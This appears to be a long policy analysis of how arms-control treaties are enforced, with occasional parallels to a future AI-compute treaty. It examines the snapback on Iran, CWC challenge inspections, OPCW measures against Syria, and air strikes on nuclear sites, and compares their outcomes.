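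The snapback may also give the Western powers something to bargain with. Ending the restored sanctions requires a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France can veto. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end their war, in which they agreed that Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on its own territory under IAEA supervision. France told the Council in July that only a lasting agreement would make it possible to consider lifting the UN sanctions. But the memorandum broke down within weeks, and since it came after almost four months of fighting, the sanctions can't have done much to bring it about.

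Iran would have good reason to doubt a new promise of sanctions relief. It was complying with the 2015 deal when the United States left. The snapback clause let the other parties quickly punish Iran for cheating, but it did not protect Iran against a US withdrawal and could not make the United States return.

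## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Some two decades before the snapback, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention used a similar device for inspections. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. States voluntarily accepted this unusually broad right, but no government appears ever to have used it, even against Syria, which went on using chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013.

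### Who can demand an inspection and who can stop it

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to request a challenge inspection. The right covers "any facility or location" in another member's territory or under its control, including sites that member has never declared. Members should, "whenever possible", first try to settle their doubts by talking to each other. A state has ten days to answer a request for clarification, whether it comes directly from another government or through the Executive Council. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have experts examine the evidence, and a concern still open after 60 days can go to a special session of all members. A member can also request a challenge inspection without taking any of these steps first.

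The accusing government sends its request to the Council and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. The Director-General checks that the request is complete but does not judge whether the suspicion is justified, and starts preparing the inspection. The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. An IAEA special inspection, by contrast, depends on the agency's own leadership deciding to ask for one.

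Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes on the 41-member Council, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members abstain. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. If both have seats, only 39 votes are available and nine abstentions are enough. Under the treaty text, the Council has 12 hours to vote, although *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2019), the best overview of how the OPCW has handled violations, gives the limit as 24.

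The accuser takes on some risk too. Its request must contain "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion, and the accused state receives the request. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. The accuser can propose an observer to accompany the inspection team. The accused state may refuse, but the final report then records the refusal.

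### The timetable

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, requires that the inspected state get at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at the agreed point of entry. The accusing state can withhold the exact location until that notice goes out, so the Council may have to vote before it knows which site is at issue. The team cannot include nationals of the accusing state or the inspected state.

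Negotiating the perimeter can take up most of the time before inspectors enter. The accusing state draws a perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building, and the inspected state can propose a different one as long as it contains the whole of the original. The two sides can negotiate for 24 hours at the point of entry, but the inspected state must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. They can then negotiate for another 72 hours at the site. If they still disagree, the inspected state's perimeter becomes final. The inspected state must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

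| Latest time for each step | Hours after arrival | Hours after notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team arrives at the point of entry | 0 | 12 |
| Inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 | 24 |
| Inspected state proposes its own perimeter | 24 | 36 |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 | 48 |
| Team gets access | 108 | 120 |
| Inspection ends | 192 | 204 |

The whole process can take 204 hours, or eight and a half days: the minimum 12 hours' notice, up to 108 hours between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site, and 84 hours of inspection, counted from entry. The inspection can run longer only if the inspected state agrees. The process can be much faster at a plant the state has already declared, where the team should reach the perimeter within 24 hours and enter after a briefing of at most three hours.

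A cheating state could use this time to remove evidence. It does not have to record what leaves the site for up to 24 hours after the notice, and it can keep the record itself for up to another 24. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can check departing vehicles, but not private cars or people on foot. Chemical evidence is harder to remove than equipment, and the inspectors can take air, soil and wastewater samples in a 50-metre band around the perimeter while they wait.

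The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning home and a final one within 30 days of the end of the inspection, or about 39 days after the notice. If the parties to an AI treaty used this procedure on day 60 of the hypothetical 20,000-chip cluster's training run, they would have the final report around day 99, which is 46 days before the run would reach 10²⁶ operations.

But the Council has no deadline for deciding what the report means, and it votes under a different rule at this stage. Trapp explains that decisions on matters of substance need two thirds of all members, or 28 of 41, so any 14 members can block a non-compliance finding. An accuser can therefore get inspectors into a site with the support of a small minority, but needs a large majority to get a judgement against the site's owner.

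### Managed access

Inspectors looking for nerve agent might also see secrets that the state is entitled to keep, such as the design of a submarine. The convention's managed access rules therefore let a site's owner protect those secrets while inspectors check compliance. The owner can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. It can also have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

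In return, the owner must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. If the suspect building is in a naval shipyard, for example, the navy could drape a cloth over a sonar unit, lift one corner to show that there is no chemical reactor underneath, and let an inspector look into a closed workshop from the doorway. The laboratory would report whether a wipe from the wall contained traces of nerve agent, but nothing about the navy's paint.

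UNSCOM could not tell whether Iraq was refusing access to hide weapons or to protect Saddam Hussein. Managed access solves this problem in principle, because it gives an innocent state a way to clear its name while protecting its secrets, which makes a flat refusal more incriminating. A clever violator would probably offer a series of unhelpful alternatives instead of refusing outright. The inspectors can only report how much the state cooperated, and the Executive Council must judge whether that was enough. States can rehearse inspections at military bases and chemical plants, but it is hard to know how the process would work with a government that was hiding something.

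### Why nobody has asked for one

By 2019 the OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections, and Trapp reports that none was a challenge inspection. That still seems to be true in late 2026. In July 2025 the Director-General was still reporting to members on the staff's readiness to carry one out, as members had asked in 2003 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). The first challenge inspection would be a major diplomatic event, and its final report would go to every member, so one is unlikely to have taken place unnoticed since then.

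Trapp thinks members avoided a challenge inspection in Syria because the political risks seemed excessive and because a failed inspection could have damaged the mechanism itself. He advised the convention's negotiators and worked at the OPCW for 13 years, so his opinion carries some weight, but he words it cautiously and does not cite any government's records. The fear is reasonable because the timetable can give a guilty state five days to clean up, and an inspection that finds nothing would help that state and embarrass the accuser.

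The chance that a state's allies would block an inspection is a weaker explanation for the lack of requests than it looks. Eleven abstentions are enough to defeat a vote to block, and they are easy to find. Syria is also close to a test case. In September 2013 the Executive Council told the OPCW's staff to inspect any site in Syria that a member linked to the weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations had settled the matter. The Council gave itself no power to stop such an inspection, yet Trapp found that no member had used this clause either. Allies probably matter more at the later stages, where 14 members can prevent a finding and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto penalties. A government that expects no penalty has little reason to risk requesting an inspection.

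Fear of exposing intelligence could explain why governments did not request challenge inspections in some cases. In 2018, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, British officials hinted that Russia had an undeclared chemical weapons programme, but they never formally pursued this at the OPCW. Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the agent. A request for a challenge inspection might have revealed too much about British sources, but Britain may also not have known which site to name. And if protecting intelligence were the main obstacle, governments should have been more willing to request an inspection where much of the evidence was public, as it was in Syria.

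There is less evidence that governments held back for fear of retaliation, meaning a request to inspect one of their own sites. That fear would discourage countries with many military secrets, above all the United States and Russia. But countries with far fewer secrets haven't requested challenge inspections either. Cuba, for instance, has accused the United States of violating the convention at its Guantanamo Bay base but hasn't requested an inspection there.

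For most violations, talking is easier than a challenge inspection. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the declarations that new members owed were still missing, usually because governments had underestimated the work, and OPCW staff helped them catch up. Members also used talks to handle a very serious breach, when Russia and the United States were both going to miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. After more than a year of negotiation, members agreed that the two countries would set new completion dates, report regularly and accept visits. They briefly considered using the convention's article on penalties but decided it would be counterproductive. Nobody disputed the facts in these cases, so a challenge inspection would have added nothing. In Syria the facts were in dispute, and years of consultation failed to settle them.

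Revill and colleagues argue that disuse has raised the political sensitivity of challenge inspections so much that they may be becoming unusable. This explains why the first request gets harder to make, since a government that breaks with decades of practice would seem to be making an exceptionally grave accusation. It can't explain the lack of requests in the first few years, when the right was new. The Council's habits probably added to the problem. Trapp notes that for about its first 15 years it decided nearly everything by consensus and put off whatever it could not agree on.

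The most plausible explanation combines several of these reasons. Consultation resolved the ordinary cases, and in the few serious ones governments thought that requesting an inspection could well embarrass them and would probably not lead to a penalty. By then, the lack of any precedent made it even harder to request one.

### Could an unused right still deter?

A government thinking of building a secret weapons plant has to consider that inspectors could be at the gate within two days of the notice and inside within five. If that deters it, there is no plant and nobody has a reason to request an inspection. On this view, the lack of requests is partly a sign of success.

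Challenge inspections deter a government only if it believes another member would request one, and each year without a request makes that harder to believe. Bashar al-Assad's government wasn't deterred, since it kept undeclared chemical weapons throughout its eleven years in the convention. But Syria joined under threat of attack, so its case is weak evidence about the much larger number of states that joined by choice.

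The best evidence of whether challenge inspections deter cheating would be the internal records of a government that cheated. Recordings of Saddam's meetings showed historians what Iraq's leaders had feared, and Syria's records may be similarly revealing. By March 2026 the OPCW had collected over 6,000 documents from Syrian sites, received another 34 sealed boxes of documents from the new government, and interviewed former weapons experts, according to a Security Council briefing in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). If the documents show that officials moved munitions so that they could empty any site within five days, the right to request a challenge inspection had some influence even though nobody used it. If officials never discussed it, the case for deterrence is weaker.

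American and British files might show whether officials ever drafted a request for a challenge inspection, and whether they dropped it for fear of finding nothing or exposing a source. A first challenge inspection would also help test whether stigma is the main obstacle, because if it is, further requests should follow fairly soon.

### Trade restrictions on non-members

Members can demand challenge inspections only of other members, so the convention's drafters had to give states a reason to join. One reason was access to trade in chemicals. The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Members may not supply chemicals in the first two schedules to non-members. They may supply Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, but the exporter's government must first get an assurance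 about how the buyer will use them.

This penalty requires no finding, referral or vote. Each member's export officials apply it to every state that has not joined the convention. It is an incentive to join rather than, as Revill and colleagues call it, a potent economic incentive to comply, because a member that cheats can go on trading unless the others agree to stop it. Nearly every state has now joined, and the trade rules may well have helped, though it is hard to separate their effect from the other reasons to join. They were not enough to bring in Syria, which stayed out for 16 years after the convention entered into force and built up a large arsenal.

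### Syria joins under threat, 2013 and 2014

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a densely populated area near Damascus. Western governments threatened air strikes, but Russia and the United States made a last-minute deal to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria submitted its accession to the convention on 14 September, and two days later a UN report confirmed the use of sarin. On 27 September the Executive Council turned the deal into a detailed programme, and the Security Council immediately backed it in Resolution 2118.

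A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN then removed the whole declared stockpile in about a year, during a civil war. The inspectors had to improvise, for example by using tamper-proof cameras with satellite positioning to watch sites from a distance. The OPCW (2026) has since verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

Few other cases of enforcement have achieved as much as quickly as the operation in Syria. It required a credible threat of force by one permanent member of the Security Council, the United States, and the cooperation of another, Russia, which was Syria's main ally. Neither the convention nor its inspectors could have supplied those. The operation also covered only what Syria chose to declare, and doubts about that declaration emerged early. Trapp contrasts Syria with a defeated state that has no choice but to accept terms, which is a fair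 description of Iraq in 1991. Assad's government cooperated for the first few months and then became steadily less helpful.

### Investigations with Syria's consent

In 2014, new reports appeared that toxic chemicals were being used in the fighting. Members could have requested a challenge inspection, started the convention's separate procedure for investigating alleged use, or named a site under the 2013 clause, but they did none of these. Instead, the Director-General set up two teams with Syria's agreement: a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether attacks had taken place, and a Declaration Assessment Team to look for gaps in what Syria had declared.

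This got inspectors into the country, but on terms that Syria and later Russia were willing to support. Trapp points out that governments had spent years negotiating the convention's own procedures, but nobody had agreed on a standard of proof for the new teams, which made their conclusions easier to attack. After the Fact-Finding Mission reported on an April 2018 attack in Douma, Russia and Syria disputed its choice of witnesses and laboratories and its conclusion that the gas cylinders had fallen from an aircraft. They would probably have objected to any damaging report, but the lack of agreed rules gave their objections more substance.

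The Fact-Finding Mission also had no mandate to say who was responsible, as the International Peace Institute (2017) notes. In 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to do that. When its investigators began to blame the Syrian armed forces for some attacks, including a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, the agreement among the major powers broke down. Russia vetoed several attempts to renew the mechanism, whose mandate ended in November 2017. In the Executive Council, Iran and Russia proposed a text that questioned the investigators' findings, while the United States and three other countries proposed one that blamed Syria. The Council adopted neither.

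Russia later used its veto in the same way against the expert panels on North Korea and Iran, but in this case the other states could turn to a body where no state has a veto. At Britain's urging, all the convention's members met in a special session in June 2018, where decisions needed two thirds of those voting. They voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators itself, and its staff set up an Investigation and Identification Team. Opponents argued that the decision in effect amended the convention and encroached on the Security Council's authority. A Chinese and Russian counter-proposal that autumn lost by 82 votes to 30.

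### The suspension of 2021

The new team issued its first report, on three attacks on the town of Latamenah in March 2017, in April 2020. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of the attacks and had dropped chlorine on the town's hospital in the third. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything connected with those attacks, disclose any other remaining weapons and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

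On 21 April 2021 the Conference of all members suspended some of Syria's rights. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Council and could no longer stand for election to the Council or hold any office in the organisation. Newsday reports that no member had received such a penalty before. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by all its obligations. The suspension did not affect its trade in chemicals.

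The decision came four years after the attacks at Latamenah and seven years after the first reports of Syrian chemical attacks since the country joined the convention. It still matters because it showed that members could formally penalise a government that Russia was protecting, which the Security Council could not do. But there is no sign that the penalty changed anything. Assad was fighting for survival in a civil war, and losing Syria's vote in The Hague mattered little to him.

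### Access after Assad

The "more than 11 years of obstruction" described in the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) ended only when Assad's government fell in December 2024. The Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and the OPCW sent experts in March, April and June (OPCW, 2025). By March 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. They found munitions, materials and facilities that Assad's government had never declared, and on 15 June 2026 the new authorities amended Syria's declaration to include them. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's *La Syrie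 démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

The Declaration Assessment Team had therefore been right to doubt Syria's account. It is less clear whether a challenge inspection would have proved this years earlier. Since 2025, Syria's government has opened sites and handed over records to inspectors, but in 2015 or 2018 a member would have had to name the right place in a war zone and hope that Syria did not empty it within five days. Even a refusal could have been useful, though, because the convention obliges members to admit challenge inspections, so there would have been a clear breach that nobody had to infer from samples and witnesses.

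Syria regained its rights on 9 July 2026, before it had met the original conditions. Under the 2021 decision, the suspension was to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed everything the Council had demanded. Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 issues raised by the staff were still open at the end of June. Members had made an exception in November 2025, allowing the Executive Council to restore the rights on the basis of "any progress made". The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this exception sets no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus, and Eyon (2026), in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, counts 66 sponsors, a record for the organisation.

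Iraq never received this kind of partial relief in the 1990s. OPCW members could be generous to Syria because its new government had no wish to defend Assad's record, and because they were restoring only its rights to vote and hold office. Syria still has to resolve the open issues and destroy what the inspectors find. The Director-General has estimated that this work will cost another 12.3 million euros in 2027.

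## Air strikes on suspected nuclear sites

In 2013 Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons under threat of Western air strikes, which did not have to be carried out. Israel and the United States have bombed suspected nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. No arms-control treaty authorised those strikes, and nothing in the NPT, the IAEA's Statute or the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member bomb another that it suspects of cheating.

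Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. A state claiming self-defence must justify itself to the Council, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, they could at least point to Council resolutions that Iraq had broken. The usual justification for bombing a nuclear site is self-defence against a weapon that does not exist yet, so its legality depends on how early a state may act against a threat. Middle East Eye, citing the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, distinguishes two readings of self-defence. Under the strict reading, a state must wait until the other side attacks. The anticipatory reading allows a first strike if an attack is about to happen, or if the enemy has the intent and the means and this is the last chance to stop it.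 Some governments would also allow preventive strikes against more distant dangers, which Milanovic considers unlawful.

The IAEA's member states resolved at its General Conference in 1985 and 1990 that "any armed attack on and threat against nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. These resolutions are not binding, and an attacker will say that the facility was not peaceful.

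### Osirak and Dair al Zour

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel claimed self-defence and said Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons there. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter (Galbraith 2025, *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities*) but imposed no penalty. Israel later treated the raid as a model for its policy of stopping openly hostile governments from acquiring nuclear weapons, which The Jewish Independent calls the Begin Doctrine after the prime minister who ordered the raid.

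Iraq stayed in the NPT and kept admitting inspectors to its declared sites. It also started a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991. Part of the programme was at Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak had stood.

Israel bombed the Syrian reactor at Dair al Zour in September 2007 and did not publicly admit it until 2018, so it offered no legal justification at the time. The raid drew much less formal criticism than the strike on Osirak, perhaps because Syria denied that the site was a reactor. Syria let inspectors visit only once, in June 2008. In 2011 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told its Board it was "deeply regrettable" that Israel had destroyed the building without anyone first reporting the site to the agency.

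The raid also made the later referral harder to win. A diplomat from an abstaining country told Crail, "If there ever was a threat, it was destroyed by the Israelis." The raid did not destroy Syria's uranium metal, however, and inspectors found it only in August 2026.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance. Galbraith reports that Israel had apparently planned the attack long before and had waited because the United States was negotiating with Iran, which suggests that the bombing was not punishment for the breach. The US Mission to the United Nations (2025) did not mention the finding in its letter to the Security Council justifying the later US strikes. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend politically, but it gave no state a legal right to use force.

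Israel attacked nuclear plants, military bases, commanders, scientists and a prison. It claimed to have killed 11 nuclear scientists, and by one estimate over 1,000 Iranians died, including more than 400 civilians. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. Its stealth bombers dropped bunker-buster bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and it fired submarine-launched missiles at Isfahan. The missiles could damage only the surface at Isfahan, reportedly because the tunnels are too deep even for bunker-busters. The IAEA assesses that the attacks affected seven facilities that had contained nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab.

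Israel told the Council that this was "the last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The United States said it was defending Israel and that peaceful measures "were exhausted". Galbraith points out that the American claim depends on the Israeli one, which is difficult to sustain. Early in 2025, US intelligence judged that Iran could turn its uranium into weapons-grade material within days, but that it was at least a year from a warhead that would fit on a missile and had not decided to build one.

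Some lawyers argue instead that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least their missile exchanges of 2024, so Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent. The strikes would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and Galbraith sees serious questions about both. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) concluded that the strikes were not lawful self-defence. At the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American bombing. But the United States, which had voted to condemn the Osirak raid in 1981, had now joined the attack and could veto any condemnation.

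### The war that began in February 2026

By February 2026 Iran and the United States were negotiating again. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, attended talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification, and technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials.

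The nuclear programme was only one of several stated reasons for this war. Trump cited both the programme and Iran's missiles when he announced the attack, according to the Center for Israel Education (2026), but his report to Congress listed the targets as missile sites, naval mining capabilities, air defences and command systems (White House, 2026). The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) justifies the war to the Council by referring to the protection of American forces, allies and shipping. It accuses Iran of building missiles as a shield for "efforts to reconstitute its nuclear program", and presents the war as the latest stage of the conflict the United States had reported in June 2025. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes met none of the criteria for self-defence, L'Orient Today reported. The strikes appear unlawful even on the anticipatory reading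 of self-defence, because nobody had shown that Iran was about to attack.

The IAEA used satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab. At Bushehr, an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from a working power reactor. The June memorandum did not end the fighting for long. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that talks had stalled and that the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes.

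### Inspectors' access since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an inspection. The inspectors planned to go the next day, but the bombing started first. They have still not seen the plant. In November 2026 the agency did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

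Also on 13 June, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi saying Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any material it moved. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records this exchange. It also reports that the agency, with Iran's agreement, stopped inspections when the attacks began, and that by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

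NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, wrote in September 2026 that Iran had barred inspectors for 15 months. That is true of the bombed sites, but access to the other sites recovered for a while.

| Period | Facilities inspectors visited |
| --- | --- |
| 13 June to late August 2025 | None |
| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged ones, at least once each |
| 28 February to mid-November 2026 | The Bushehr power plant only |

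By February, IAEA inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reported this on 27 February, the day before the war began. The timing suggests that the second round of attacks ended much of the access the agency had regained after the first.

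The loss had other causes besides the strikes. Inspectors had been shut out of Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on inspections in November 2025, on the day the Board passed a resolution against Iran. But until the bombing, inspectors could still check the most dangerous material, and they had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency is supposed to check such material every month, so by mid-November 2026 it had missed about 17 checks in a row.

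Iran blames the attackers. In September, Najafi (2026) told the Board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the agency had been the first to suspend verification. He invoked the treaty-law rules on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances, and insisted that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations. In the Western reply, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) said that no technical or nuclear-safety reason kept inspectors out of the sites and that safeguards cannot be suspended under any circumstances.

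Iran's argument is reasonable for the weeks when bombs were falling. It is weaker for the months in between, and hard to reconcile with Iran's law suspending cooperation. Iran could also have sent the agency a written account of its uranium without letting inspectors in, although its officials might fear that it would serve as a target list. In November Iran refused even to discuss inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

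### Do strikes delay a bomb or encourage one?

The case for bombing is that it delays a nuclear weapon when diplomacy fails. Reactors and enrichment plants take years to build, so destroying them sets a program back even if the government still wants a bomb. In the meantime the government might fall or accept a deal. Supporters often cite Osirak, because Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no nuclear weapon when it went to war over Kuwait nine years after the strike.

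Evidence from Iraqi sources makes Osirak a much weaker example of a successful strike. In a 2011 article in *International Security*, Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid and was only drifting towards the option of one. The raid led Saddam Hussein to start a programme in secret. He released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run the enrichment work, and by one often-quoted estimate the programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. Enrichment was a slower route to a bomb than the reactor might have been, and the programme was badly managed. Braut-Hegghammer still concluded that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

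The raid's value depends largely on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. He had nuclear ambitions before 1981, so he might have started a weapons programme anyway and finished it sooner. But the political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. There is fairly good evidence that the raid made Iraq's programme larger and more secret, but the claim that it prevented an Iraqi bomb rests on a guess about how Iraq would have used a closely watched reactor. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the secret programme, and without them Iraq might have built a bomb despite the delay the raid caused.

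Syria is a better example for those who favour strikes. Nobody has found signs that it tried to replace the reactor. Civil war broke out four years after the raid, and Islamic State later held the area around the site. But Syria had only one reactor, apparently built with North Korean help, and probably could not have replaced it alone. Iran, by contrast, makes its own centrifuges and had almost ten tonnes of enriched uranium when the bombing began.

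Iran in 2025 also resembled Iraq in 1981 in one worrying respect, since American intelligence thought Iran's leaders had not decided to build a bomb. There is no public evidence that they have decided to since. *Iran is Refusing to Engage in Nuclear Talks* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that Iran was quickly expanding a fortified underground site at Behjatabad, which it linked to the nuclear programme. That would fit the argument that strikes drive programmes into hiding, but inspectors lack the access to check the report.

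### The uncertain damage in Iran

Trump said the June 2025 strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Galbraith cited other assessments suggesting that Iran could recover within months. In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service still said it was unclear how the two rounds of strikes had affected enrichment.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to have been operating, and Iranian officials have said that enrichment has stopped. But the IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60% survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The agency thinks more than 200 kilograms of it remain at one site, enough for at least four bombs if enriched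 further. In February 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but it could not go in to find out why.

The strikes therefore did more harm to Iran's ability to enrich uranium than to its existing stock. An enrichment plant is large and fixed in place, but a few hundred kilograms of uranium can be moved by truck. This problem would be worse for a strike on a data centre, because the operator could copy a trained model to another country beforehand.

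The lack of information does not show that the strikes failed or that Iran is secretly rebuilding. Iran has not tested a bomb since June 2025, but that does not show the strikes worked, because it might not have built one in that time anyway. The United States' own conduct is some evidence that the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than Trump claimed. Its March 2026 letter calls the earlier strikes "crippling", yet it went to war again just over eight months after them, partly on the ground that Iran was trying to restore the programme. By November 2026 it was offering up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that American intelligence had not made up for the missing inspections.

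## What the cases share and how treaties between great powers differ

Bombing Iran's nuclear plants did more physical damage than any treaty body could have, but it ended inspections at the sites that mattered most. Several treaty mechanisms produced a correct finding or a heavy penalty, but the accused government usually carried on as before. Governments that changed course generally both faced serious pressure and stood to gain by complying.

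Parties to treaties between great powers have fewer ways to enforce them. Neither side can realistically bomb the other or get the Security Council to sanction it, so both have relied on talks, withholding their own cooperation and leaving the treaty. Those tools settled one important dispute, over a Soviet radar in the 1980s, and failed in two more recent ones.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who could start it | Who could block it | Time taken | What it found | Did conduct change? |
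| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA referral of North Korea, 1993 | A majority of the IAEA Board | Any permanent member could veto sanctions | 13.5 years from referral to first sanctions | Plutonium figures that did not match | For about eight years, after a deal with the United States |
| IAEA referral of Iran, 2006 | A majority of the IAEA Board | Any permanent member could veto sanctions | 4.4 years from public suspicion to first sanctions | Some 18 years of hidden nuclear work | Not until the 2015 deal |
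| IAEA referral of Syria, 2011 | A majority of the IAEA Board | Any permanent member could veto sanctions | 15 years from finding to closure | A probable reactor | Only after the government fell |
| UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–98 | The Security Council | Iraq, by obstruction | Over seven years, never certified complete | Chemical, biological and missile programmes | Yes, though Iraq could not prove it |
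| Removal of Syria's chemical weapons, 2013–14 | The United States and Russia, through the OPCW and the Council | Either of them | About a year | The stockpile Syria declared | Partly; Syria kept some weapons and went on using them |
| Suspension of Syria's OPCW rights, 2021 | Two thirds of members voting | More than a third of members voting | Four years after the attacks | Sarin and chlorine attacks | No |
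| Challenge inspection | Any member | 31 of 41 Executive Council members | Up to 8.5 days | Nothing; apparently never used | Unknown |
| Snapback on Iran, 2025 | Any party to the 2015 deal | Nine Council members, if no permanent member vetoed | 30 days from notice, after 5.6 years of talks | No finding required | No; access for inspectors got worse |
| Air strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Nobody in practice | Days | Nothing | Enrichment apparently stopped; inspectors lost the bombed sites |

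The snapback was the fastest treaty procedure ever used, and it had one of the smallest effects. It bypassed the veto and cut the wait for a penalty to 30 days, but Iran still did not comply. The effort to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons took a year and needed Russia's consent, but it led to their destruction. A way around the veto helps to get a penalty imposed, but whether the penalty works seems to depend on other things.

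### Why some governments gave way

How much harm a state could do to an attacker probably explains these cases better than weakness in general. Iraq had just lost a war in 1991, Syria was more than two years into a civil war in 2013, and North Korea was poor and isolated in 1993. But North Korea could have shelled Seoul, the South Korean capital, and it refused the IAEA's special inspection and eventually built a bomb.

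A powerful protector matters too, though Syria's history suggests that what the protector wants at the time matters more than whether there is one. Russia was Syria's ally throughout. In 2011 it opposed the nuclear referral, and the Council did nothing. In 2013 it helped remove Syria's chemical weapons, and in 2017 it vetoed the investigation of further attacks. The United States was threatening air strikes on Syria in 2013, so giving up the stockpile was probably better than the strikes for Russia as well as for Syria.

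Existing pressure helped in Iraq, which was under embargo before UNSCOM arrived. By September 2025, Iran had been under severe American sanctions for seven years and had been at war three months earlier, but it still did not meet the Europeans' demands. One difference may be that Iraq's leaders initially expected compliance to end the embargo, while Iran had already seen the United States abandon a deal Iran was complying with.

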